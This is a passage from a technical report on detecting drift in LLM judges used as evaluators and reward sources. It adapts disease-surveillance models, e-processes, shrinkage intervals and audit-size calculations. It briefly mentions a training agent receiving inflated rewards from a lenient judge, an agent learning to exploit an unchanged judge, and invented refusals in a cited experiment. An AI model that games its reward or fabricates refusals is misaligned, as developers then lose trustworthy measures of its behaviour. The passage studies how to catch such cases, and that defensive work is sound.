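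Repeated reviews of the same anchors add little because, like repeated judge calls, they average out only the judge's randomness. The earlier example used variances of 0.02 between items and 0.02 from the judge's randomness. If half of that randomness comes from the reference scores, four reviews of 16 anchors lower the standard error only from 0.050 to 0.045. Fresh audits help more because each one adds new outputs. Four audits of 16 outputs halve the standard error of the slice's current gap, from 0.075 to 0.0375.

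Epidemiologists who monitor disease in small areas also get new cases in every period, so their data resemble fresh audits more than rescored anchors. They have developed models to find areas whose disease rates do not follow the common trend.

### Looking for unstable areas

Abellan, Richardson and Best (2008), in *Use of Space–Time Models to Investigate the Stability of Patterns of Disease*, studied birth defects in England from 1983 to 1998. They divided the country into 970 grid squares and modelled the risk in each square and year on the log-odds scale:

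log-odds of risk = α + λᵢ + ξₜ + νᵢₜ

Here α is the overall level, λᵢ is the usual difference between area i and the rest, ξₜ is the common trend, and νᵢₜ is the area's departure from that trend in year t. The departures come from a mixture like the ones in the previous section:

with probability p: νᵢₜ ~ N(0, τ₁²)

with probability 1 − p: νᵢₜ ~ N(0, τ₂²), where τ₂ > τ₁

The model gives each area and year a probability of belonging to the second group, which has the larger departures. One of the two proposed rules calls an area unstable if that probability exceeds a cutoff in at least one year. The other uses the average of the area's three highest probabilities.

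To test the rules, Abellan and colleagues simulated 16 years of data for 309 areas and made some unstable. With a cutoff of 0.5, the first rule produced few false positives and missed about 20% of the unstable areas. These rates come from simulations in which 26 or 59 areas were unstable, a much larger share than one slice in 40. They also tried a single normal distribution for all the departures, but it blurred the difference between stable and unstable areas.

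In the real data, the first rule flagged 125 squares. Two of them peaked suddenly in 1997 because reported kidney malformations rose. Abellan and colleagues contacted the local register, whose staff traced the rise to a change in how they recorded cases. A developer could similarly find that an alarm comes from a change in data processing rather than in the judge.

The model is less suited to lasting shifts. It treats departures in different years as unrelated, and the area's usual level λᵢ absorbs part of the shift. If a slice drifts by 0.15 halfway through 16 reviews, its overall average rises by 0.075. The departures are then −0.075 before the change and +0.075 after it, half the size of the actual drift.

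### A shared trend or a separate one

Li, Best and colleagues, in *BaySTDetect*, give each area a choice between two complete trends. (This is a different Li from the author of *Who Drifted*, whose experiments come later in this section.) The number of cases in area i at time t follows a Poisson distribution with mean Eᵢₜ·μᵢₜ, where Eᵢₜ is the expected number of cases and μᵢₜ is the relative risk:

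shared trend: log μᵢₜ = α₀ + ηᵢ + γₜ

own trend: log μᵢₜ = uᵢ + kᵢₜ

Areas that follow the shared trend can have different levels ηᵢ, but they rise and fall together with γₜ. An area that follows its own trend has a separate level uᵢ and path kᵢₜ. Both γ and k follow random walks, so each value tends to be close to the one before. The prior gives every area a 95% probability of following the shared trend, which the data then raise or lower.

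When an area follows its own trend, the model estimates its level and path separately instead of pulling them toward the others. But the model must first classify the area as unusual, which depends on how much the separate trends can vary. Li, Best and colleagues (2010) explain the problem in *Bayesian model choice for detecting unusual temporal patterns in small area data*, which presents an earlier version of the method. If all areas share a single estimate of this variance, the model smooths away the few real departures, just as shrinkage hides one drifting slice among 40. The earlier version sets this variance above that of the shared trend, while the later version gives each area its own variance.

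BaySTDetect ranks areas by their probability of following the shared trend, lowest first, and flags as many as it can while the average probability among the flagged areas stays below 0.05. If the lowest four probabilities are 0.01, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20, the method flags the first three, whose average is 0.04, because adding the fourth would raise the average to 0.08. This average is the model's estimate of the share of false alarms among the flagged areas, so it is reliable only if the model is.

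A developer could adapt the method to judge drift by replacing the Poisson distribution with the normal model for direct estimates:

yᵢₜ | θᵢₜ ~ N(θᵢₜ, s²)

where θᵢₜ is either aᵢ + gₜ, with a common trend g, or bᵢ + kᵢₜ, with a trend for that slice alone. If the developer rescored the same anchors each month, the model would also need to allow for errors that persist from one review to the next.

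The 95% prior makes the method cautious. In *Investigating trends in asthma and COPD through multiple data sources*, Boulieri, Hansell and Blangiardo (2016) applied it to lung disease in 211 English health areas over eight months. They used a simpler rule that flagged an area only if its probability of following the common trend was below 0.05, and no area met it for prescriptions or deaths. The Isle of Wight came closest, at 0.13 for prescriptions. With a prior of 0.95, the data must favour a separate trend by a factor of about 127 to reach 0.13, and by a factor of 361 to reach 0.05. The island's unusual pattern may have been real, because an earlier project there on inhaler use had reduced prescriptions.

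The prior can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling for identifying unusual and unstable trends in mammography utilisation*, Duncan, White and Mengersen (2016) found that 58% of the areas they studied in Brisbane did not follow the common trend. If a judge update affected a similar share of slices in different ways, the common trend would describe only a minority of slices.

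### A simulation with 15 unusual areas

BaySTDetect makes one decision about each area for the whole period, so it cannot identify when the unusual behaviour began. Boulieri, Bennett and Blangiardo (2018), in *A Bayesian mixture modeling approach for public health surveillance*, extended it to decide separately for each area and time. The probability φᵢₜ that area i follows the shared trend at time t becomes

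log-odds of φᵢₜ = πᵢ + δₜ + log-odds of τ

The term πᵢ makes neighbouring areas more alike, and δₜ does the same for neighbouring times. The parameter τ has a uniform prior between 0.9 and 1, which allows for up to about 10% of observations to be unusual. The extended model flags an area at a given time if its probability of following the shared trend is below 0.05.

The researchers compared the two models on simulated hospital admissions for asthma in 211 areas over 15 time points. They gave 15 of the areas unusual trends and generated 50 datasets for each scenario. In the table, sensitivity is the share of unusual cases that the model flagged, and the false-positive proportion is the share of flagged cases that were not unusual.

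| Scenario | BaySTDetect: sensitivity | BaySTDetect: false-positive proportion | Extended: sensitivity | Extended: false-positive proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated areas, isolated times | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Isolated areas, variable departure | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Isolated areas, steady departure | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Neighbouring areas, variable departure | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
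| Isolated areas, variable departure, more expected cases | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Isolated areas, variable departure, half the expected cases | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

BaySTDetect found almost every unusual area but also flagged about five ordinary ones in a typical dataset. Its rule was meant to keep false alarms below about 5% of flagged areas, but they made up 20% to 33%, with the highest share when there were more cases. The extended model had far fewer false alarms. When there were no unusual areas, it flagged at least one area in 8% of datasets, compared with 26% for BaySTDetect.

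The two sensitivities are not directly comparable because Boulieri and colleagues scored BaySTDetect on whole areas and the extended model on each combination of area and time. If the extended model found all 15 areas but missed one unusual month in five, its sensitivity would be 0.80. A developer who only wants to know which slices to investigate may therefore find the extended model more useful than they would expect from the table.

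In the last row, which matters most for small slices, halving the expected cases lowered the extended model's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.48. Halving the number of audited outputs in each slice should also reduce sensitivity, although the exact numbers would differ for judge scores. Boulieri and colleagues suggest that the prior for the variance of the separate trends may not suit sparse data.

Two other results limit how useful the models would be for monitoring a judge. A judge update would probably cause a steady shift, and the extended model had many more false alarms for that pattern. Sensitivity was also higher when unusual areas were next to each other, but slices have no map that defines neighbours. Boulieri and colleagues recommend the original BaySTDetect for series of fewer than ten time points, so a developer with monthly reviews would need ten months of data before the extension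 was worthwhile.

Blangiardo, Boulieri and colleagues (2020), in *Advances in spatiotemporal models for non-communicable disease surveillance*, used a similar simulation to compare the extended model with Abellan and colleagues' mixture and with standard disease mapping. The standard model, which flagged areas by exceedance probability, found 98% of the unusual areas at a cutoff of 0.8, but 79% of the areas it flagged were ordinary. At a cutoff of 0.9, it found 66%, and 19% of the flagged areas were ordinary. Abellan and colleagues' mixture found 77% with no false positives under one rule, and 97% under the other, with 22% of flagged areas ordinary. The extended model's results are identical to those in the second row of the table, so they probably also count months instead of whole areas.

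The comparison supports using a model that assumes a few areas are unusual. It also shows how much the results depend on the flagging rule, which Blangiardo and colleagues recommend choosing through simulations based on the data at hand. A developer could simulate 40 slices with the actual number of audited outputs and add drift to one.

### Evidence that can be checked at any time

The opposite approach is to test each slice separately, without shrinkage, but ordinary tests don't account for repeated checks. A developer who tests one stable slice every month at the 5% level, using new data each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If each check instead uses all the data accumulated so far, the chance is 19% after ten checks and keeps rising toward 100% as checks continue. With 40 slices, false alarms are almost certain.

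An e-process is a running measure of evidence that avoids this problem. It works like a series of fair bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Suppose people audit a slice's outputs one at a time. Let x be the gap between the judge's score and the human score on an output, minus the slice's average gap at the reference date. The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each output by

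1 + λ·x

The developer must choose the stake λ before seeing the new scores and keep it small enough that the factor can never be negative. With a stake of 0.5, an output with a gap 0.20 above the reference average multiplies the wealth by 1.10, and one with a gap 0.20 below the average multiplies it by 0.90.

If the slice has not drifted, x averages zero, so the factor averages 1 whatever the stake, and the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/a is at most a. If a stable slice reached a wealth of 10 more than 10% of the time, a bettor could stop there and have an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible with fair bets. A developer can therefore check the wealth after every output and raise an alarm if it reaches 10, with at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

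The simplest adjustment for many slices is the Bonferroni correction. To keep the total false-alarm probability at 10% over 40 slices, the alarm threshold for each slice must rise from a wealth of 10 to 400. This works even if the slices overlap and their errors are related.

The correction costs surprisingly little. Suppose a slice drifts by 0.15, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.30, and the reference gap is zero. With a stake of 1, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.10 per audited output. Reaching the alarm then takes roughly this many outputs from the slice:

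| Number of slices | Wealth needed for an alarm | Audited outputs needed in the drifting slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 23 |
| 40 | 400 | 59 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 68 |

At 16 audited outputs a month, collecting 59 takes almost four months. A separate test's required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of slices, while the sample each slice needs under the shrinkage formulas grows in direct proportion to the number of slices. Adding stable slices therefore does little harm to a separate test.

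The test does not estimate the size of the drift or use other slices to reduce noise. It also needs an accurate reference gap, because even a small error in that gap will eventually cause an alarm. A developer can avoid this by testing only for drift above a margin, but a margin of 0.05 would nearly double the number of outputs needed, from 59 to about 114.

With a stake of 1, a stable slice steadily loses wealth and has only about 0.004 left after 100 outputs. If it then drifted, it would need about 50 more outputs to make up the loss. Li avoids most of this loss by setting the stake from past scores, at roughly the average departure divided by the average squared departure. The stake then stays close to zero until there are signs of a change, but it may respond slowly after a long stable period. In Li's simulations the change always came after 300 of 1,200 items, so they don't show how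 much a longer stable period would delay detection.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

In *Who Drifted*, Li runs two sets of e-processes at once. One tests for a decline in a product's quality, using a strong judge's scores on a sample of outputs and a cheap judge's scores on all of them. The other tests for a change in the strong judge by having it rescore human-labelled anchors. When the product's scores fall, the anchors help show whether the product or the judge has changed.

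Li used two datasets with 1,498 items each. HelpSteer2 contains assistant responses on six kinds of topic, which people rated on five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. The other contains summaries of Reddit posts from five groups of forums, rated on four attributes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strong judge and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the cheap one. Li scored every item in advance, then simulated streams of 1,200 items from the stored scores, usually 60 streams per condition.

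In the first experiment, quality declined in only one topic. After item 300, Li drew the creative-writing responses from items that the strong judge had rated low on helpfulness but the cheap judge had rated high. The product monitor either pooled all topics or tested each combination of topic and attribute separately.

The pooled monitor never detected a mild decline. The separate tests missed 98% of cases when the strong judge scored 10% of the items, 50% when it scored 20% and about 27% when it scored 30%. For a severe decline, the pooled monitor missed 68% of cases when the judge scored 20% of the items and 58% when it scored 30%, while the separate tests missed 12% and 5%. Splitting by topic was therefore necessary, but each topic also needed enough scores. The mild decline used only 21 different items and the severe one a single extreme item, so the exact percentages may not apply to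 other data.

Li then tested three kinds of change in the judge:

- a simulated drop of 0.25 in its scores, with added noise
- a real change of version, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which mostly made scores more lenient
- a real change of prompt that told the same model to grade more strictly

The strict prompt lowered average scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five HelpSteer2 attributes and by 0.10 to 0.23 on the summaries. The monitor attributed a product alarm to the judge if an anchor alarm came before it or within a set number of items (the guard window) after it. If the anchor alarm came later or not at all, the monitor attributed the product alarm to the product.

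The table shows how often it correctly blamed the judge when only the judge had changed, out of 60 streams:

| Change in the judge | Anchors | HelpSteer2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drop | 200, one rescored every 5 items | 60 | 55 |
| Simulated drop | 50, one rescored every 20 items | 12 | 2 |
| New version | 200, one rescored every 5 items | 60 | 50 |
| New version | 50, one rescored every 20 items | 4 | 4 |
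| Strict prompt, guard window of 300 items | 200, one rescored every 5 items | 57 | 60 |

With too few anchors, the monitor wrongly attributed the simulated drop to the product in 48 of the 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 58 of the 60 summary streams. The lower scores triggered the product alarm long before there was enough anchor data to detect the change in the judge. Monitoring the product more can therefore make attribution worse unless the developer also rescores anchors more often.

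A wider guard window helped. Under the strict prompt, Li ran 120 HelpSteer2 streams, half of which also had a real decline in the product. The monitor blamed only the product in 29 of them with a window of 50 items and in 10 with a window of 300. For the summaries, the number fell from five to zero. (The paper reports this last result as a perfect 240 out of 240, but its table contains only 120 such streams.)

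The new version is a weaker test of attribution. It made the judge more lenient, and the product monitor flags only falling scores, so the change could not have triggered an alarm. Li acknowledges this. But leniency is the main concern for a developer who uses the judge as a reward, and only the anchors can detect it here.

Li also compared the e-process with two other tests on the same anchor scores. A common z-test, repeated after every score without correction, raised a false alarm in 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the e-process. Page–Hinkley, a standard change detector that Li calibrated on 60 streams without drift, raised false alarms in 8%. But it detected the new judge version in only 8% of streams, while the e-process detected it in 97%.

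These simulations probably make false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. An unchanged judge always returned its stored score, so the reference average was exact, but a real judge can give different scores to the same item. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, scoring 200 anchors once leaves an error of about 0.007 in the reference average. An error that small would cause a false alarm only after thousands of further scores, but with five anchors in a slice the error would be 0.045. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce this error.

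The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. The cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points, the strong judge's sample of outputs for about 30 and the anchors for 20. A cheaper configuration cost 21% as much but missed most declines in the product. These figures cover only calls to the judges, because the datasets already included human ratings. A developer without such ratings would also have to pay people to score 200 anchors, and more if each slice needed its own set.

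### A judge that changes in only one slice

Li's product monitor tests each topic separately, but the anchor test combines anchors from all topics and runs a separate e-process only for each attribute and direction of change. Li chose this design because a change in the judge will plausibly affect every topic, and acknowledges that it makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect. The experiments with real judge changes could not measure how much harder, because the new version or the new prompt scored every item.

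Li's repetitions of the experiment with the simulated drop are not evidence on this point. They covered 28 combinations of topic and attribute in HelpSteer2, and Li detected the changed judge in nearly every stream. But the combinations differed only in where the product's quality declined. Since the anchor test ignores topics, its results had to be similar for all of them.

Averaging over all anchors dilutes drift in a single topic. If the six topics are equally common among the anchors and the judge drifts by 0.15 in one of them, the average moves by 0.025. The new judge version moved the average by up to 0.072, and a change in one topic alone would have to be 0.43 to move it that far.

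Suppose the gap between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.30. At Li's alarm threshold, detecting an average shift of 0.025 would take at least 1,300 anchor scores, or about 6,600 items in the stream. A separate anchor test for each topic would need a higher threshold, but it could detect the drift of 0.15 after about 63 scores in that topic. If topics are sampled equally, that takes about 380 anchor scores in total, or 1,900 items. This is more than three times as fast, but still too slow for Li's streams, which ended 900 items after the change.

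The pooled anchors could also cause the monitor to attribute a change in the judge to the product. If the judge became stricter only on Swahili, falling Swahili scores would trigger the product monitor's alarm, but the anchor test probably would not detect the change. The monitor would then report that the product had become worse. If the judge instead became more lenient on Swahili, the product scores would not fall, so neither test would be likely to raise an alarm, even though an agent in training could be receiving inflated rewards for Swahili outputs.

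Li lists separate anchor tests for each topic as future work. A developer could make these tests more sensitive by comparing each anchor's new score with its own reference score instead of the average gap. In the running example, this would lower the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.20, so detecting a small shift would take less than half as many scores.

The number of anchors would still limit what the tests can show. Spreading 200 anchors over 40 slices leaves five in each. If the item-level changes have a standard deviation of 0.20, the average change on five anchors can easily differ from the slice's true drift by 0.09, however often the judge rescores them. After a judge update, a slice with no drift could therefore trigger an alarm because the scores on its five anchors happened to rise. The e-process would have correctly detected a change in the judge on those anchors, but the developer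 would need human scores on other outputs to tell whether the whole slice had drifted.

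## Intervals, alarms and where to spend human audits

Whichever model a developer uses, they have to choose which slices to check by hand. A point estimate is not enough, because a slice with an estimated drift of 0.03 could be stable or could have drifted by 0.15. An interval around each estimate shows this uncertainty, and an alarm rule uses the interval to decide whether to flag the slice for checking. Shrinkage changes both the intervals and the alarms, and a developer who overlooks this can send human raters to the wrong slices.

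### Coverage of one slice and average coverage

An interval's coverage is the probability that it contains the true value. The ordinary 95% interval around a direct estimate, y ± 1.96·s, has 95% coverage in every slice, whatever that slice's true drift. The usual shrinkage interval is

w·y + (1 − w)·μ ± 1.96·s·√w

and its 95% coverage is only an average over true drifts that follow the model's normal distribution.

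In the 40-slice example, with w fixed at 0.18 and μ at zero, the shrinkage interval extends 0.042 in each direction, compared with 0.098 for the direct one. For a stable slice, the shrinkage interval excludes zero only if the direct estimate is more than 4.6 standard errors away, which practically never happens. For the drifting slice, it includes the true drift of 0.15 only if the direct estimate is at least 0.59, which is almost nine standard errors too high. The intervals therefore cover the 39 stable slices almost always and the drifting slice almost never. Average coverage is 39/40, or 97.5%, which is above the nominal 95%.

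*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* reports coverage averaged across subgroups. Its shrinkage intervals for language-model accuracy were about 20% narrower than the direct intervals, and on most datasets they contained at least 90% of the subgroups' true accuracies, compared with a nominal 95%. A few subgroups could still have intervals that almost always miss their true accuracy.

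### Robust intervals

If the true drifts are not normally distributed, even the average coverage can fall short. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that the average coverage of the usual 95% intervals can be as low as 74%. Coverage can fall furthest when shrinkage is strong. The paper's rule of thumb is that the loss stays below five percentage points if w is at least 0.3. At the example's w of 0.18, its formula gives a worst-case average coverage of about 88%.

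Their remedy keeps the shrinkage estimate but puts a wider interval around it. With a target of zero, shrinkage gives a slice with true drift θ a bias of (1 − w)·θ toward zero, while the estimate's standard deviation is w·s. The ratio of the two is

b = (1 − w)·θ/(w·s)

An interval of the form w·y ± χ·w·s misses the true drift with probability

Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b)

The developer doesn't know b for any particular slice, but can estimate τ², the average of θ² over all slices, and this fixes the average of b² at s²/τ². Armstrong and colleagues find the distribution of b with that average square that gives the highest miss rate, then choose χ so that this rate is 5%.

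In the example, s²/τ² is 4.4 and χ comes to about 7.7, which gives a half-width of 0.070. In the worst case for this interval, about 6% of slices have drifted by 0.10 and the rest are stable. The intervals then miss those few slices 88% of the time, and the average coverage is still 95%. The drifting slice in the example has a b of 13.3, far above 7.7, so the robust interval misses it too:

| Interval | Half-width | Coverage, stable slices | Coverage, drifting slice | Average |
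|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.098 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Usual shrinkage | 0.042 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 97.5% |
| Robust shrinkage | 0.070 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 97.5% |

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals fail for units that lie far from their predicted values, which are roughly the units for which the shrinkage estimate is less accurate than the direct one. They argue that anyone who chooses shrinkage has already put the group's accuracy ahead of the individual's, so the intervals should follow the same priority. That argument suits a developer who wants an overview of 40 slices, but not one looking for the single slice that has drifted.

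An older result cited in the paper shows that an interval with 95% coverage for every unit can be at most 15% shorter on average than the direct interval, so there is little room for a better compromise. A developer can narrow the gap between average and per-slice coverage for groups of slices, because the robust method controls average coverage for each value of the features in the regression. If low-resource languages are a feature, the intervals for those languages have the right coverage on average, but they can still miss one drifting language among ten.

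The method is most useful where shrinkage is strong and there are many units. Armstrong and colleagues applied it to estimates of how 595 American commuting zones affect children's later incomes. For children of poorer parents, the average w was 0.09, and the robust 90% intervals were about a quarter as long as the direct ones. The usual shrinkage intervals were even shorter, but could have missed 23% of the true effects instead of the intended 10%.

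The guarantee also requires many units, because it depends on good estimates of τ². In simulations with 100 to 500 units and ten measurements per unit, robust 95% intervals had an average coverage of at least 91.8% when measurement errors were normal, but as little as 87.8% when the errors were skewed. Coverage is likely to be similar or worse for a developer with 40 slices of 16 anchors each, where judge scores may change a lot on a few items.

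The robust intervals don't make a good alarm either. The usual target for drift is close to zero, and with w fixed, the direct estimate would have to reach 0.38 before the robust interval excluded zero, whereas the direct interval excludes zero at 0.10.

### Values, ranks and spread

Like Richardson and colleagues, Shen and Louis (1998) point out in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models* that shrinkage estimates can be poor for ranking units or for showing the distribution of their true values.

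Neither direct nor shrinkage estimates reproduce the distribution of true drifts across slices. With equal standard errors, direct estimates have a variance of τ² + s², which is larger than the true variance τ², and shrinkage estimates have a variance of w·τ², which is smaller. Suppose an evaluation has 400 slices, true drifts are normal with mean zero, and both τ and s are 0.05. On average, nine slices have drifted by more than 0.10, but about 31 direct estimates and only one shrinkage estimate exceed that limit. A developer who used either set of estimates to count the slices with a serious problem would report a badly wrong number.

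One correction is to multiply each slice's distance from the mean by √w instead of w, which restores the variance of the estimates to τ². In the 40-slice example, this raises the drifting slice's estimate from 0.031 to 0.066. With w fixed, an alarm limit of 0.05 on the corrected estimates is the same as a limit of 0.11 on the direct ones. This limit catches the drifting slice 78% of the time, with about one false alarm every two reviews. The corrected estimates have a higher expected squared error than ordinary shrinkage estimates, so they are the wrong choice for stating how far a typical slice has drifted.

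To rank slices, the developer can calculate each slice's expected rank, which is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other slice has drifted more. In the earlier example of unequal slices, the estimate was 0.043 for the slice with 400 anchors and 0.031 for the one with 16, but under the model there is still a 30% chance that the smaller slice has drifted more. A slice with very few anchors has roughly even odds against most others, so its expected rank is near the middle whether or not its drift is average.

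Shen and Louis's triple-goal method serves all three aims with one set of estimates. It ranks the slices by expected rank, estimates the distribution of the true drifts, and gives each slice the value that matches its rank in that distribution. Lockwood, in the documentation for the R function *triple_goal*, describes the method as a way to counter the small spread of ordinary shrinkage estimates. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, acknowledge that no single set of estimates can be optimal for all three goals, but favour one set that does well on each because it makes results easier to communicate and more credible. For judge monitoring, separate numbers are probably safer, since readers can't tell which question a compromise estimate was meant to answer.

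### Reporting only the worst slice

At the end of a review, a developer may report only the slice with the largest estimated drift. That estimate is usually too high, because a slice is more likely to rank first when sampling error inflates its estimate. If none of 40 slices has drifted, the largest direct estimate still averages 0.108, more than twice the alarm limit, and its ordinary 95% interval contains the true value of zero only 36% of the time.

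The bias depends on which slice has the largest direct estimate. In the running example, it is the drifting slice in 78% of reviews. Its estimate then averages 0.167, compared with a true drift of 0.15, and the ordinary interval covers the true drift 97% of the time. In the other 22%, a stable slice has the largest estimate, which averages 0.122, and the interval covers its true drift of zero only 17% of the time. Over all reviews, coverage is 79%.

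Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, call the figure over all reviews marginal coverage and the figure for one particular winner selective coverage. Their example is a study that singles out the worst school in a county. The superintendent may care only how often such findings are right overall, but the school's staff want to know how reliable the finding is when their school is selected. A developer who runs the whole monitoring programme is like the superintendent, and the team responsible for Swahili is like the school's staff.

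Marginal coverage is easy to secure. A Bonferroni correction for 40 slices widens the interval from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors (0.161) on each side, so the interval around an estimate of 0.15 includes zero. Selective coverage is much harder to secure. Hoff and Tokdar prove that any procedure with exactly 95% selective coverage for all true means produces intervals with infinite expected width.

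The trouble arises when the top slice wins narrowly. Suppose it leads the second by 0.005, or a tenth of a standard error. A slice with very low true drift that came first by chance would be expected to win by a margin this small. An interval of the type proposed by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey allows for this possibility, so it would extend about 37 standard errors, or 1.8, below the estimate. True drift cannot be below −1, so the interval would include every possible negative value. The proof assumes that the means are unbounded, but bounding them does not make such an interval useful.

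Hoff and Tokdar also tried intervals that account for the selection using empirical Bayes estimates of the other groups' means. In simulations with 50 other groups that differed little, selective coverage stayed close to 95% even for a group with a two-in-100,000 chance of coming first. When the groups differed more, coverage fell to about 80% for the least likely winners. These intervals were wider than those with only marginal coverage.

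Shrinkage can replace the marginal correction if the prior is right, much as Gelman and colleagues argue for multiple comparisons. With w at 0.18 and a target of zero, the top estimate among stable slices, which averages 0.108, shrinks to 0.020. But the developer doesn't know whether the top slice is stable or drifting. Having people score new outputs from that slice is a simpler way to find out, because sampling error in the first estimate doesn't affect the new scores.

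### Setting the alarm by its costs

Before asking for new data, the developer needs a rule for which slices to flag. Let p be the exceedance probability, here the probability that a slice's true drift is above 0.05. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a slice above the limit. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)·F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p·M. The alarm is cheaper when

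p > F/(F + M)

The cutoff is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad. The drifting slice has a p of 0.18, so it triggers an alarm in the second case but not in the first. It triggers one whenever a miss is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

With w and μ fixed, each cutoff corresponds to a limit on the direct estimates, from which the error rates follow:

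| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Cutoff | Limit on the direct estimate | Chance of catching the drifting slice | False alarms per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.256 | 2% | almost none |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.106 | 81% | 0.7 |

The right cutoff depends on both the slice and the action the alarm triggers. If the alarm only sends a few dozen outputs to human raters, F is small and a low cutoff makes sense. If it halts a training run, F is much larger. A developer can therefore use one cutoff for ordering an audit and a higher one for stopping training. A lower cutoff may also make sense for a slice that supplies a large share of the training data or covers medical advice.

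The rule counts every miss equally, although a drift of 0.15 inflates rewards more than one of 0.06. If the harm is proportional to the amount by which drift exceeds the limit, the developer should compare slices by their expected excess. The slice with 400 anchors is more likely to exceed the limit than the small slice (0.22 compared with 0.18), but its expected excess is lower (0.0012 compared with 0.0021). The developer should then audit the small slice first because its drift could be much larger.

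All of this depends on whether the model's probabilities are right. For the same direct estimate of 0.15, the mixture model described earlier, which assumes that 5% of slices have drifted, puts the probability of a drift above 0.05 at 0.47. This lowers the break-even cost ratio from 4.6 to 1.1. Forty slices are too few to tell which model is correct, so the developer's assumption about how rare drift is may matter as much as the assessment of costs. As a precaution, the developer can flag a slice if either model's probability passes the cutoff, though this means more audits.

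### How many items an audit needs

A developer who prefers not to rely on a model of the other slices can test each slice separately. For a one-sided test, the number of items needed is

n = [(z₁ + z₂)·σ/δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation of one item's measurement and δ is the drift to detect. The value z₁ sets the false-alarm rate, and z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a drift of that size. To keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5% across 40 slices, each test gets 0.05/40 = 0.00125, so z₁ is 3.02. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

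The table gives the number of items per slice for anchors, where σ is 0.20, and for audits of current outputs, where the gap between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.30:

| Data | Drift of 0.15 | Drift of 0.10 | Drift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 27 | 60 | about 240 |
| One audit, reference gap already known | 60 | 135 | 538 |
| Two audits, items at each date | 120 | 269 | 1,076 |

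The running example's 16 anchors are too few. The corrected limit would be 0.151, so the test would catch the drifting slice just under half the time. Twenty-seven anchors in each of 40 slices make 1,080 items, which is feasible for many developers because people score anchors only once. Detecting a drift of 0.05 would take about 9,600 items in total.

Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many anchors. Adding slices has little effect on the number needed in each slice, as with the sequential tests. To detect a drift of 0.15, a developer with one slice would need 11 anchors, and one with 400 slices would need 37 in each. The limit below which drift does not matter therefore affects the number of anchors more than any other choice in the plan, and it should reflect how much leniency harms training.

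These sizes are minimums. The calculation uses a normal approximation far out in the tail, where it is least accurate for small samples of skewed score changes. It also assumes that σ is known and the items are independent. In the earlier example of 16 anchors in four clusters, correlation within clusters multiplied the variance by 2.5. The same factor would raise the requirement here from 27 anchors to 67.

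### Screening first, then auditing

Most slices are stable, so auditing them all to the same standard wastes most of the human effort. A two-stage plan uses anchor scores, which are easier to get, to choose which slices to audit, then collects fresh human scores only for those.

In the first stage, the judge rescores the 16 anchors in each slice, and the developer flags every slice with a direct estimate above 0.082. As calculated earlier, this catches the drifting slice 91% of the time and flags about two stable slices per review. The limit corresponds to an exceedance probability of about 0.07, so it suits a developer who considers a miss about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary audit.

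In the second stage, people score a random sample of outputs from each flagged slice. The sample should include outputs from both the reference date and the present, because the slice's original gap is rarely known precisely. With only 16 human scores from the reference date, the standard error would stay above 0.075 however many new outputs people scored. Developers should therefore store old outputs and the judge's original scores, so that people can score more of those outputs once a slice is flagged.

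The second test needs a correction only for the flagged slices, because the new samples are independent of the screening. With three flagged slices and 90% power, detecting a drift of 0.15 takes about 93 outputs per slice at each date, or roughly 560 human scores in total. The whole procedure finds the drifting slice about 82% of the time (0.91 × 0.90). Auditing all 40 slices at both dates with 80% power would take 9,600 scores.

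The developer should leave the first-stage anchor scores out of the second-stage estimate. Stable slices that pass the screen have an average direct estimate of 0.10 entirely because of how they were selected, and combining the two sets of scores would carry part of that error into the final result.

Because the screen relies on anchors, it misses an agent that has learned to exploit an unchanged judge, so some of the audit budget has to go to slices it has not flagged. If people score 40 current outputs in each of five such slices every month, chosen in rotation, they reach every slice about once every eight months. Forty outputs are too few for a precise estimate of drift, but people read the outputs as they score them, and reading even a handful would have exposed the invented refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

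In this plan, shrinkage can still reduce noise in the overview of the stable slices and provide the exceedance probabilities for slices of different sizes. But the decision about a flagged slice should be based on that slice's own audit.

### Stopping before the slice has enough data

A developer can collect data until the estimate is precise enough, rather than fixing the number of items in advance. *Knowing When to Stop*, from the UK AI Security Institute, automates this for language-model evaluations. The software stops sampling a group of items when the group's 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width (0.05 in the paper's tests) or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine test settings, each with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item, it removed 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the overall score by an average of 0.006.

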